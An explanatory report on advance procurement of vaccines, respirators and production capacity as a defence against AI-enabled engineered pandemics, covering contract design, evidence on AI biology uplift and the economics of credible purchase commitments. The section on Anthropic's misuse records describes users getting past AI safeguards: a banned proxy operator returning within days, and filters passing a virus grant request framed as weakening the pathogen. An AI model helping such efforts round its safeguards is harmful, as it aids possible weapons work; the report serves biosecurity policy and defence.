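# Pre-committed procurement as a defence against AI-enabled biological attacks

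## What buying in advance means and what an engineered pandemic would require

Pre-committed procurement is any binding arrangement, made before an emergency, to buy goods, hold them or pay for the capacity to make them. Governments use it for products that few people need in an ordinary year but almost everyone needs in a crisis. These include vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests (together, medical countermeasures) and personal protective equipment (PPE) such as respirators, gowns and gloves.

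A newer reason to buy in advance is the risk of an engineered pandemic, which starts from a pathogen that people have deliberately built or modified. Scharfman and Strahle (2026) argue in *Biosecurity Strategy* that cheaper bioengineering and better AI models are together increasing the number of people who could try to cause one. The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) concludes in *Pandemic Preparation is AI Safety* that AI risk makes pandemic preparation more valuable.

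The terms of the contracts a government signs today will in large part determine whether workers are protected and vaccines are made in the first months of an engineered pandemic. Owning some stock beforehand is not enough. When disposable masks ran short in 2020, inadequate stockpiles left millions of workers without proper respiratory protection, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*.

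### Four instruments

An advance market commitment (AMC) is a pledged fund that subsidises purchases of any product meeting set standards, usually in return for a capped price. Suppose a donor promises to top up the price of any qualifying vaccine to $10 a dose for the first 10 million doses that poor countries buy. If a country pays $3 a dose, the fund pays the manufacturer the other $7.

An advance purchase agreement is a contract with a named supplier to buy a stated quantity of a product before regulators have approved it or the supplier has made it. A health ministry might order 10 million doses of one firm's vaccine at $10 each, provided regulators approve it. If they do, the ministry owes $100 million even if the outbreak has ended. Some agreements take effect only after a trigger, which is a condition fixed in advance, such as the World Health Organization (WHO) declaring an international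 emergency. Thornton, Wilson and Gandhi (2022), in *“No Regrets” Purchasing in a pandemic*, call these "sleeping contracts" because they may lie dormant for years.

People often confuse advance market commitments (AMCs) with advance purchase agreements, and official names have added to the confusion. COVAX, the international scheme that bought COVID-19 vaccines for poorer countries, had an arm called the COVAX AMC. Thornton and colleagues point out that this arm was a group of advance purchase agreements, and that it was called an AMC partly because donors already knew the term and had a budget line for it.

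A rotated stockpile is a reserve whose keeper moves goods into everyday use before they expire and replaces them with new ones. For example, a government might pay a distributor to hold 6 million respirators on top of its normal inventory. Each month the distributor sells the oldest 500,000 to hospitals and replaces them with new ones, so no respirator stays in storage for more than a year. When a supplier stores, rotates and replaces the goods under contract, the arrangement is called vendor-managed inventory.

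Under a capacity contract, a government pays a manufacturer to keep production lines ready, whether or not it orders any goods. *Framework contract signed under EU4Health to guarantee a fast response* (2023), from HaDEA, the agency that runs the EU's health programmes, describes one that the EU signed that year with four contractors for a network called EU FAB. The contractors keep their plants up to date and their staff trained so that, in a declared emergency, they can switch to making up to 325 million vaccine doses a year between them for the EU.

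### Who carries which risk

Each contract determines who loses money if the product does not work, the demand never appears, the goods expire, or the buyer does not pay.

| Instrument | Product does not work | Demand does not appear | Goods expire | Buyer does not pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC | Firm | Mostly the firm; the sponsor supports the price but does not guarantee sales | Firm until sale, then the purchasing country | Firm, with a guarantee it can enforce in court |
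| Advance purchase agreement | Firm, except for money the buyer has paid upfront | Buyer | Buyer, after delivery | Firm, for whatever the buyer has not prepaid |
| Rotated stockpile | Buyer | Buyer | Vendor, if it manages the stock; otherwise the buyer | Vendor, at each budget round |
| Capacity contract | Buyer, if the lines cannot make what the emergency calls for | Buyer, up to the value of the fee | Little to expire except materials, which the firm keeps current | Firm, at each renewal |

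An AMC differs from an advance purchase agreement mainly in how it splits demand risk. The Center for Global Development, a think tank that designed AMCs in detail, defends leaving some of this risk with firms because they carry it in rich countries too, and it gives them a reason to make the best vaccine they can. The argument is weaker in a pandemic, because a firm that expands a factory in the first weeks of an outbreak may find the outbreak over before the first batch ships. For that reason, Thornton and colleagues judge the subsidy kind of AMC less relevant to pandemics. They describe another version, in which the buyer promises to purchase a total quantity from whichever firms qualify. It would cover the risk of demand collapsing while keeping firms in competition, but when they wrote, no government had taken up proposals to use it for COVID-19 vaccines.

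UNICEF's purchase of Zika tests shows how a buyer can take on demand risk. During the 2015–16 epidemic, nobody could predict how many tests countries would need. With $10 million from the US aid agency USAID, UNICEF offered advance purchase agreements to several developers of rapid tests, on condition that outside laboratories confirmed the tests' accuracy. Three tests from two manufacturers passed, and UNICEF committed to buying about 1.2 million over three years. Developers strongly suggested that the offer had influenced their investment decisions. But the epidemic waned, and by 2022 no major new outbreak had created lasting demand for the tests. Thornton and colleagues argue that the purchase should be judged by what UNICEF knew when it signed, so a surplus doesn't prove it was a mistake, because the agreement was only needed while demand was uncertain.

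Rotating stock reduces the risk that it expires in reserve. The National Academies' *Building Resilience into the Nation's Medical Product Supply Chains* (2022), a report by a US expert committee, recommends storing reserves next to a factory or distribution warehouse, so that goods spend a set time in reserve and then leave through normal sales. The vendor then manages the rotation, which it understands better than a government does, but the government can no longer easily see what it has. Vendors that own the stock until someone uses it may promise the same unit to several customers, and nobody finds out until all of them ask for it at once. Vendors also have no profit motive to keep emergency stock, so the committee wants governments to pay the cost of holding it and to audit vendors' performance well before an emergency.

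The risk of non-payment also hurts the buyer, because suppliers that expect it invest too little. In one version, which economists call the hold-up problem, a firm expects the buyer to force the price down once the investment is made. For advance market commitments, the Center for Global Development proposes a two-sided contract, which a firm can enforce in court more easily than a prize or a one-sided offer. An independent committee, rather than the sponsor, would decide whether a vaccine qualifies. By contrast, the European Commission's *Commission signs joint procurement contract for COVID-19 vaccines* (2025) describes a deal that lets 14 countries order up to 4 million doses from the Spanish firm HIPRA with no minimum purchase. The deal makes ordering easier, but because the countries could order nothing, HIPRA cannot borrow against it or rely on it to build a production line.

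### How an engineered pandemic differs for a purchaser

The head of Gavi, the international vaccine funder, argues in Gavi's *Preparing for AI-Enabled Bioweapons* that whether a pathogen is natural or man-made may not matter much to those treating its victims, and that health systems may not know which they face. The distinction matters more to purchasers, because they have to choose products in advance, and several assumptions that help them choose for natural outbreaks could fail in an attack.

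One assumption is that the pathogen will resemble something already on a list. Scientists have recently used AI to produce novel viruses (Guerra 2026, *Newly created viruses are a warning*). Scharfman and Strahle suggest that engineering could also get around the evolutionary trade-offs that limit natural pathogens, such as the one between spreading easily and killing often. That is conjecture about future tools, but it is a reason not to treat past pandemics as the worst case. Yet when the biosecurity specialist Tom Inglesby (2023) reviewed the field, a large majority of government funding for pandemic vaccines and medicines was for known pathogens.

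An attack could also start in many places, whereas natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents generally begin in one, which gives everyone else some warning. *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023) considers a worst case in which an attacker releases several pathogens in several travel hubs. Each would spread faster than it would from one city, and defenders would need a response to every one. Such an attack could undermine a common way of saving money on reserves, in which regions share a smaller stock because their peaks come at different times. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rethinking Industry's Role in a National Emergency* relies on this when it proposes moving a modest reserve of ventilators around the US as a pandemic travels. If every region peaked together, none would have spare stock to lend.

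An attacker might choose or alter a pathogen so that existing drugs and vaccines work poorly against it. A large stock of a single drug is therefore worth less against an attack than against a natural outbreak, because the attacker may know what has been stockpiled. This is true even if the purchaser does not know how likely such an attack is.

Finally, every country would want the same goods at the same time, as happens in natural pandemics. In 2020 most of the world's PPE production was in China, and lockdowns and export restrictions cut supply just as demand jumped. Gopal and colleagues advise governments to assume that in a sufficiently lethal pandemic most international trade would stop. No treaty yet obliges countries to share these goods. *Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic ‘Biodefence’, Industry And Health Leaders Urge* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reported in October that the WHO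 Pandemic Agreement could not come into force until countries settled an annex on sharing pathogen samples and the resulting benefits. Without such rules, each government that reserves supply gives the others a reason to do the same.

### Four tests for a contract

These differences suggest four tests to apply to any contract.

The first requirement is fast supply, because there would be little time to respond. Gopal and colleagues calculate that COVID-19 vaccines took 586 days to reach a billion people. The US National Biodefense Strategy aims to make vaccines widely available to residents within 130 days of sequencing a new pathogen, and the international 100 Days Mission aims to develop one within 100 days. Yet the Omicron variant infected about a quarter of North Americans and nearly half of Europeans within 100 days of its sequencing. People would presumably be more cautious with a deadlier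 virus, so Omicron may overstate how fast it would spread. Even a vaccine programme that met its target would leave people relying on other goods for several months.

How large a stock the gap requires depends on ramp time, the time a factory needs to go from normal output to emergency output. Ignoring whatever the factory delivers in the meantime, the stock has to cover:

*number of workers × units used per worker per day × ramp time in days*

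Giving 5 million workers one disposable respirator each per day through a 90-day ramp time would take 450 million respirators. If workers can safely wear each respirator five times, the total falls to 90 million, and halving the ramp time would halve it again. This is why stock and capacity contracts work best together. The National Academies committee notes that stock is available at once, but the government must pay for materials, labour and storage in advance, while reserved capacity postpones some of that cost but delivers later. For a product that is expensive to store, it may be enough to stock only what will be used during the ramp period.

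Stockpiles and reserved capacity are not much use if the quantities are far off. In early 2020 the US national stockpile held 12,700 ventilators, more than 2,000 of which did not work, while estimates suggested the country might need up to 115,000 more. Manufacturers worldwide could make at most about 45,000 a year, according to an article in MIT Sloan Management Review. The article therefore proposes a further layer for the rarest emergencies, in which firms from other industries keep designs and production methods current so that they can create new capacity.

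The next test is whether the goods would help before anyone has identified the pathogen. PPE has an advantage here. *The four pillars*, a biosecurity strategy essay, observes that any pathogen must enter a body before it can do harm, so a good enough barrier works regardless of what the pathogen is. But *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (2025) cites an analysis finding that disposable N95 respirators, which filter at least 95% of test particles, would not keep indoor workers safe from a virus as transmissible as measles and as deadly as the 1918 influenza. Vaccine factories partly pass the test if their production lines can switch between vaccines. The EU tried to allow for this by reserving lines for three vaccine technologies, as the European Commission (2022) specified in its call for tenders. A finished vaccine against one known disease would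 be of little use unless the outbreak were of that disease or a close relative.

A contract must also last through years without a crisis. MIT Sloan Management Review roughly estimates that severe pandemics have occurred once every 20 to 40 years, and nobody can say how often deliberate ones might. Reig Jofre, one of the EU FAB suppliers, has a four-year contract that the EU can extend to eight, according to Zawya's *EU secures vaccine deals with Pfizer and others for future pandemic*. Covering a gap of 20 to 40 years would take three to five such contracts in a row, all running their full eight years and each signed by a government with other uses for the money. After the 2009 influenza pandemic drew down the US stockpile, Congress never paid to replace what was used, and much of what remained had expired by 2020. Madhav, Mazet and colleagues describe a cycle of "panic and neglect" that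 COVID-19 did not break. An arrangement that is partly funded by ordinary sales, or that would be costly to cancel, should be more likely to last than one that needs a new appropriation every year.

The last test is whether both the buyer and the supplier are reliable. A buyer is reliable if it must pay what it promised and cannot change the product standard afterwards. A supplier is reliable if it can deliver even when its other customers, and perhaps its own government, want the same goods. Legal action is a limited remedy if a supplier fails, because a court judgment cannot provide doses when people need them. According to EUbusiness, two manufacturers fell well short on their EU vaccine contracts in the first half of 2021, and the Commission took one of them to court.

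Physical arrangements matter as much as legal ones. The US Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR, 2026) warns that extra production lines on one site may all fail in the same flood or power cut, and it now includes measures such as backup sites in federal manufacturing awards. Buyers also need to test their emergency procedures. The EU has a special regulation for securing medical countermeasures in a declared emergency. The European Commission's *Review of the implementation of the operations* of its health emergency authority, which covers the period to November 2024, could not assess the regulation's use because the EU had never activated it.

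## How much AI raises the risk, from tests, incidents and forecasts

How much a government should spend on advance contracts depends partly on how likely an engineered pandemic is. Nobody is known to have caused one, so there are no past cases from which to calculate the odds. Estimates of AI's effect rely on tests of AI models and the people using them, suspicious activity that AI companies have found, and forecasts. Tests measure knowledge or laboratory performance, which is only part of what an attack would take. Incident reports show that somebody tried something, but not how many others did. Forecasts are judgements, even when they are expressed as precise numbers.

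### Written tests

Before releasing a large language model (LLM, the kind of AI behind chatbots), the leading companies test how much it could help with dangerous biology and publish the results in a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model High for biology, the rating for a model that could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. It does not rate the model Critical, which would mean it could help an expert develop a dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole engineering process without a human.

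For the High rating, OpenAI used four written tests about laboratory work and compared the results with those of human experts. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions, so a low score may only mean that the model declined to answer. OpenAI therefore also calculates an upper limit by counting every refusal as correct.

| Test | Expert threshold | Astra's score | Score counting refusals as correct |
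|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Fixing errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Knowledge that usually comes from hands-on work | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four tests, although it passed the hands-on knowledge test only if refusals count as correct. OpenAI thinks two of those three tests may now be too easy to be useful. OpenAI calls the High rating precautionary and accepts that trials in real laboratories could change it.

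SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, also tested Astra before its release, with OpenAI's content filters switched off. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 57.8% on SecureBio's virology test, the highest result the nonprofit had seen. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% when SecureBio tested it in April 2026. But on a test of knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, Astra scored 61.6%, below the 67.6% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

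That predecessor had already scored higher than every human expert on each of the knowledge tests in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Higher scores on such tests now add little information about risk. SecureBio's biologists learned more by questioning the model at length. They found that it gave experts meaningful help, but that a human still had to direct the work because its judgement was limited.

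### Designing something new

Scientists have already used AI to produce new viruses, as Guerra's commentary noted. For policy, it matters how soon people without a specialist team could do the same, and whether the result could harm humans. OpenAI's four tests for the Critical rating are relevant to the first question. In these tests, a model predicts the results of laboratory experiments on proteins and viruses that are not themselves threats. Astra scored below the threshold on all four, including a score of 0.40 on one where the threshold was 0.60. But OpenAI acknowledges that the thresholds are hard to set, and for three of the tests it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

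Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about its Claude Mythos 5.1 model in September. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Three months earlier, Anthropic had found this judgement much less clear for Mythos 5 than for previous models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced groups. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, noted that the assessment depends on evaluations that take a lot of human work. These are difficult to repeat for every new model, so a purchaser may learn late that a model can replace those experts.

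### Novices in a laboratory

An AI model's high scores on written virology tests do not show that an untrained person could do the work with its help. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation. That summer, the nonprofit Active Site ran a randomised controlled trial to find out whether this ability helped novices.

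*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Of these, 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. Everyone worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. The organisers told them what to achieve but not how, and assessors judged the results without knowing who had used AI.

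The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks that together served as a proxy for making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

Other results were more favourable to AI. In one core task, growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps into which the researchers divided the work. Using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. The AI models were least useful when participants had to choose the right genetic material and reagents, because they often recommended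 the wrong ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. On the main measure, the margin of error puts the AI group's success rate anywhere from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. The top of that range would mean a success rate of about 17%, roughly ten percentage points higher than without AI, which would be a large enough increase to matter. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* converts test results into a yearly probability of attack, using past cases, expert opinion and rates from comparable events. Its worked example combines a ten-point rise in the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a complex pathogen with a worrying result from a study of attack planning. The Active Site trial makes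 so large an effect look unlikely, but it can't rule it out.

AI helped novices much more with computer tasks than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding problems from about 5% to more than 17%. The two trials suggest that by 2025 AI had made it much easier to find the right answer and only slightly easier, if at all, to do the physical work. Models and people's skill at using them have improved since then, so a repeat of the laboratory trial could turn out differently.

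### Five cases from Anthropic's records

Company records show what some people try to do with AI on their own, outside the trials that test what people can do with it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which researchers used the company's Claude models for work that could support the development of biological weapons. As far as Anthropic knows, no company had published such evidence before.

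In the first case, Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project aimed to make a virus more dangerous, and the work was planned for a military research institute. Investigators traced the request to a service that let dozens of life scientists use AI models in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days, and Claude later helped edit the project's research documents.

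In another case, a researcher spent several weeks planning experiments on how an animal virus adapts to mammals. The filters restricted the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which the company judged to have given limited help, mostly with data analysis and study design. A third user had a far more capable model, Opus 5, draft an entire grant application for virus research in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The filters allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken the virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. The remaining two cases concerned toxins, which do not spread from person to person, so these cases have little bearing on what to buy for a pandemic.

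All the people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company could not determine whether the research had a legitimate purpose. Vaccine research can look much like research on a biological weapon.

The five cases can't be turned into a rate, because Anthropic chose them for being notable and cannot count people who escaped its notice or used another company's model. The closest it comes to a total is about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science, which it found by searching 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial. Because Anthropic withholds the names of the countries and institutions, outsiders cannot check its reading of the evidence. It concludes that researchers linked to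 these states want to use its models for work with possible military uses and go to some trouble to do so. It does not think the cases show that an attack with Claude's help is imminent.

### Skill, materials and testing

Sceptics argue that a lack of knowledge was never the main thing stopping attackers. In the Active Site trial, about 95% of the participants with AI failed to complete the core tasks, which supports the sceptics on hands-on skill. Participants also had an easier start than an attacker would, because the organisers supplied a laboratory and all the materials. OpenAI describes access to laboratories and sensitive materials as a remaining barrier, though not an absolute one.

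Testing is a further obstacle, especially for anyone trying to make something new, because only an experiment can show whether a computer-generated design works. OpenAI scored Astra's DNA designs using another AI model's predictions. It is now retiring that test, partly because a good score did not establish that a design would work in reality. An attacker would have the same difficulty, and could not discover how a new pathogen spreads among people without releasing it.

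The counterargument is that these obstacles are much lower for trained people who already have a laboratory. The scientists in Anthropic's cases had institutional support, and at least some appeared to have the biological materials as well. SecureBio assessed GPT-5.5 and thought that its tendency to withhold practical detail probably limited its value to novices, but that it might still help experienced people plan research and identify the difficult steps. The Active Site trial provides little evidence about this group because it recruited people with almost no laboratory experience. Its participants also had only eight weeks of half-days, while a determined group could keep trying for years.

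Laboratory robots could also replace some of the manual skill required, and SecureBio now tests whether models can write the code to run them. The sceptics have the better evidence on novices using mid-2025 models, but the evidence on trained groups using current models is thinner and more worrying.

### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 specialists in biosecurity and biology and 22 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the institute asked them for the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI models reached certain levels of capability, according to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy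 of safeguards*.

The institute later ran a second survey around the Active Site trial. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report the answers of 77 people: 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They considered a slightly broader event, an outbreak in 2028 that causes either 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. They gave one forecast before the trial's results were known, and 65 gave another afterwards. They also estimated the risk if a future trial with newer models found that AI helped much more.

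| Survey | Condition | Median risk in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Baseline | 0.3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI reaches certain capabilities | 1.5% |
| Parry and colleagues | Before the trial results | 0.3% |
| Parry and colleagues | After the trial results | 0.2% |
| Parry and colleagues | A future trial finds 25% success with AI and 5% without | 0.7% |
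| Parry and colleagues | A future trial finds 50% success | 1.3% |

The forecasters disagreed widely. Before the trial results, a quarter of those in the second survey put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high. Their predictions on related questions were also poor. The median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core laboratory tasks, about five times the true figure, and the median virologist expected 40%. Most forecasters made the opposite error on written tests, where AI models have improved faster than they expected.

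This makes it hard to know how seriously to take the 1.5% figure. It is conditional on models reaching certain scores in evaluations, which no longer looks unlikely now that models beat every expert SecureBio has tested. But in the trial, models with high scores gave little practical help. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again, 26 lowered their estimates and nine raised them. Most expected slow progress. Their median forecast was that 7% of participants using AI would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

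*Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* reports that the experts in the first survey expected the risk to fall back close to the baseline if companies protected their models and the law required suppliers to screen orders for synthetic genetic material. Neither safeguard is currently complete. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk requests after its limited release, while the best models refused more than 90%.

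### A range for purchasers

On these forecasts, AI plausibly adds between almost nothing and about 1.2 percentage points a year to the risk. The low end comes from the median forecaster, who put the risk from all human causes at 0.2% a year after seeing the trial results. That figure includes laboratory accidents, so AI's share must be smaller and could be close to zero. The high end is the increase that experts in the first survey expected from more capable AI. The scenario in which a future trial finds a fivefold benefit adds about 0.4 points, a reasonable middle case for the cost-benefit models discussed later. The EU's capacity contracts can run for eight years, and over that time 0.4 points a year would amount to an added chance of about 3%, and 1.2 points to about 9%.

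Those figures cover any outbreak that kills more than 100,000 people, and one severe enough to shut down essential services would be less likely. The figures are forecasts for 2028, and the risk could be higher later in a long contract if models keep improving and safeguards do not.

The evidence is even less informative about which pathogen to prepare for. The forecasters estimated the size of an outbreak, not its cause, and Anthropic found work with possible military uses across a wide range of topics. This is a reason to prefer goods that are not specific to one pathogen, such as respirators. They would also be useful in a natural pandemic or after a laboratory accident, so money spent on them would not be wasted if the estimates of AI risk turn out to be too high.

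Vaccines and drugs for known threats still deserve some of the budget, because OpenAI and Anthropic both treat their latest models as able to help people make weapons that already exist. Both companies think their models still cannot design new ones, but they reassess this with each release, so their view could change during a procurement contract, which may run for eight years.

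## The economic theory of a credible promise to buy

A company will build a factory for an emergency only if it expects the government to pay a fair price once the factory exists. Economists have worked out in some detail when that expectation is reasonable, mostly by studying vaccines for poor countries. Some promises that sound generous give a manufacturer no reason to build extra capacity.

### The hold-up problem

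Suppose a vaccine costs $1 a dose to make, and building the factory adds another $2 for each dose it will produce. The firm needs $3 a dose to break even, and the government is happy to agree to that before construction. Once the factory is built, the firm cannot recover the construction money. It would now rather sell at $1.50 than not sell at all, so the government can push the price down to that level. A firm that expects this will build a smaller factory or none at all.

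This is the hold-up problem. It is worst when one buyer dominates the market and the public wants low prices, as is often true of vaccines. A credible commitment would get the government more doses by removing its power to renegotiate.

### A model of the bargain

Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, produced the first formal analysis of AMCs. All three had advised on the first real one, which paid for pneumococcal vaccines. Their model has a firm, a poor country that uses the vaccine and a donor that pays for it. The donor announces its terms, the firm invests, and only then do the donor and the firm bargain over price and quantity. The model uses these symbols:

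| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| R | Cost of research and development, which is the same however many doses the firm makes |
| K | Cost of building enough capacity for one more dose a year |
| c | Cost of making a dose once the factory exists |
| β | The firm's share of the gains from bargaining, between 0 and 1 |
| F | Size of the donor's fund |
| s | Subsidy the fund pays on each dose |

The analysis starts with a vaccine that is nearly ready, so the firm has already spent R and only has to decide how much capacity to build. Multiplying K by the interest rate gives a yearly capacity cost per dose, κ, which can be compared with yearly sales.

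If the donor owned the factory, it would keep adding capacity until one more dose was worth only what it cost:

*value of the last dose = c + κ*

An independent firm pays all of κ but receives only the share β of the gains. It therefore stops building sooner, when:

*value of the last dose = c + κ/β*

Suppose the costs are still $1 and $2, as in the example above, and the donor values the first dose each year at $10. This value falls by $1 for every additional 10 million doses. The efficient capacity is then 70 million doses a year, where the last dose is worth the $3 it costs. A firm that gets half the gains from bargaining builds 50 million. A firm that gets a quarter acts as if capacity cost $8 a dose instead of $2, and builds only 10 million.

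### Which promises increase capacity

A fund, however large, does not help if the donor can still spend the money on something else. Each dollar the firm receives is then a dollar the donor gives up, so the two sides bargain exactly as they would have without a fund. Kremer and colleagues therefore assume that the donor puts the money in escrow, an account that an outside party holds for a single purpose. They add that the firm may need a right to sue if anyone diverts the money.

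Escrow is not enough, because the payout rule also matters. Suppose a $300 million fund pays $3 a dose until it runs out, which is enough for 100 million doses. A firm with capacity for 20 million doses a year empties the fund in five years, and a firm with capacity for 50 million empties it in two. Ignoring interest, both collect $300 million, so the larger factory only brings the money in sooner.

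If the escrow account earns interest, a firm gains nothing by being paid sooner, because the money left in the account grows as fast as it would in the firm's own bank. In the model, this kind of subsidy does not increase a monopolist's capacity, and the same is true for several competing firms as long as they use all their capacity. A subsidy that never ran out would work better, but it would be expensive to guarantee. Paying $3 per dose on 50 million doses a year, forever, would take a $3 billion endowment earning 5% interest.

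A supply commitment solves this by tying each firm's share of the fund to the capacity it commits. Suppose the donor sets a target of 50 million doses a year and divides the $300 million in proportion. The firm with capacity for 20 million can now collect at most $120 million, while the firm with capacity for 50 million can collect the full $300 million. Every extra million doses of yearly capacity brings in another $6 million, up to the target. In the model, a well-designed supply commitment works as well as a permanent subsidy, without requiring the donor to promise money indefinitely.

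Capacity still falls short of the efficient level because the donor pays the same rate for every unit. Offering more to get the last few million doses means paying more for all the others too, so the donor stops early to save money. A forcing contract avoids this problem: the donor pays the whole fund if the firm supplies a stated quantity and nothing if it supplies less. The donor can set that quantity at the efficient level and make the fund just large enough for the firm to accept.

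The table applies the formulas from the model to the earlier example, with a firm that gets a quarter of the gains from bargaining.

| Promise | Capacity, doses a year | Size of fund, as a yearly amount | Firm's yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 million | None | $1 million |
| Supply commitment | 56 million | $258 million | $39 million |
| Forcing contract | 70 million | $180 million | $1 million |

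The forcing contract produces more capacity from a smaller fund because it leaves the firm no better off than it would be without a deal. The funds look large next to the profits partly because the firm keeps only a quarter of the money, and the donor gets the rest back by bargaining down the price it pays on top of the subsidy.

Some government contracts signed during COVID-19 looked like forcing contracts. For example, the US promised Pfizer about $2 billion for its first 100 million doses, provided regulators authorised the vaccine. Kremer and colleagues note that their theory favours this type of contract for building capacity.

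A forcing contract is harder to write in practice than in the model, because the donor needs to know the firm's costs. The economists who advised on the pneumococcal AMC interviewed manufacturers and consultants and still could not narrow down what a dose cost to make. If the donor guesses too low, the firm refuses and there is no vaccine. If it guesses too high, the firm makes a large profit, and critics can call the contract a giveaway once the true costs come out. *Advance Market Commitments* (2020), a shorter paper by the same three economists, argues for erring on the high side, because the harm to health from a failed deal far outweighs the money lost by overpaying.

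A buyer that pays for the factory itself also risks the firm collecting the money and then selling the plant, or building a poor one and abandoning it. In the model, the buyer avoids this by paying for delivered doses instead. That doesn't help much with a factory meant to stand ready for years, so a government paying for reserve capacity would have to inspect and test it.

### Products that do not exist yet

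The best contract changes when the firm still has to invent the product. The firm must then decide whether to spend R on research at all, and that decision depends more on the total reward than on how the reward rises with capacity. The per-dose subsidy that did nothing for a finished vaccine can now help by making the research worth doing.

The fund has to be larger than the shortfall it covers because the firm keeps only part of the money. Suppose research costs $500 million, the firm expects to earn $300 million from the vaccine without any help, and it gets half the gains from bargaining. The shortfall is $200 million, but the fund must be $400 million. Even then, the firm will build too small a factory once it has a vaccine. A government that wants a new vaccine quickly and in large quantities needs to reward both the invention and the capacity to produce it.

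Describing a product years before it exists is also hard. A firm might develop something that meets the written standard but is of little use to patients. The donor might not reject it, because once the money is in escrow, the donor and the firm can both gain by accepting the product and splitting the fund. Kremer and colleagues propose that the country receiving the vaccine pay a small part of the price. A country will not spend its own money on a vaccine that doesn't work, so the copayment acts as what they call a "kill switch".

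This safeguard would be hard to copy in biodefence. A government buying for its own population is both funder and customer, so there is no separate buyer to reject a bad product. Hospitals could do this for respirators, which they use every day, but nobody uses a vaccine against a pathogen that has not appeared. Biodefence would therefore rely more on an independent committee like the one the Center for Global Development proposed to judge whether a vaccine qualifies.

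Buyers have one advantage when a vaccine is still years from market, because neither they nor the firm knows what the firm's costs will be. Closer to market, the firm usually knows its costs and the buyer does not, so the firm can demand a higher price. In some cases, the buyer saves enough by committing early to offset the cost of research.

Governments can also move products closer to market before an emergency. In 2025 the economist Alex Tabarrok recommended a library of vaccines that had already been through early trials. Conversable Economist's *prepping for the next pandemic* (2025), which quotes him, gives an estimated cost of $2.8 billion to $3.7 billion for at least one candidate against each of 11 dangerous viruses. In the model's terms, this spending would pay much of R in advance. The library would be less useful against an engineered pathogen that resembled none of the 11.

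### Why governments neglect their promises

In the model, the donor wants to keep its promise and only needs a way to prove it. Real governments also change their minds. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is the best choice when it is made but no longer looks best when the time comes to carry it out. Hold-up is one example, since a government that sincerely offers $3 a dose will prefer to pay $1.50 after the factory opens. Neglect is another, since paying to keep a reserve seems obviously worthwhile right after a pandemic, but cutting that payment looks like an easy saving in the eighth quiet year.

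*A Pandemic Trust Fund* (Tabarrok, 2020) gives California as an example. In 2006 the state announced that it would invest hundreds of millions of dollars in emergency preparations, including mobile hospitals and a stockpile of supplies. In 2011, facing a $26 billion deficit, it stopped paying to store and maintain them, without ever having used the hospitals.

Voters may encourage this. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending in more than 3,000 US counties. Relief spending won votes for the president's party. Raising it from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.8 percentage points in a county. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, had no detectable effect on votes.

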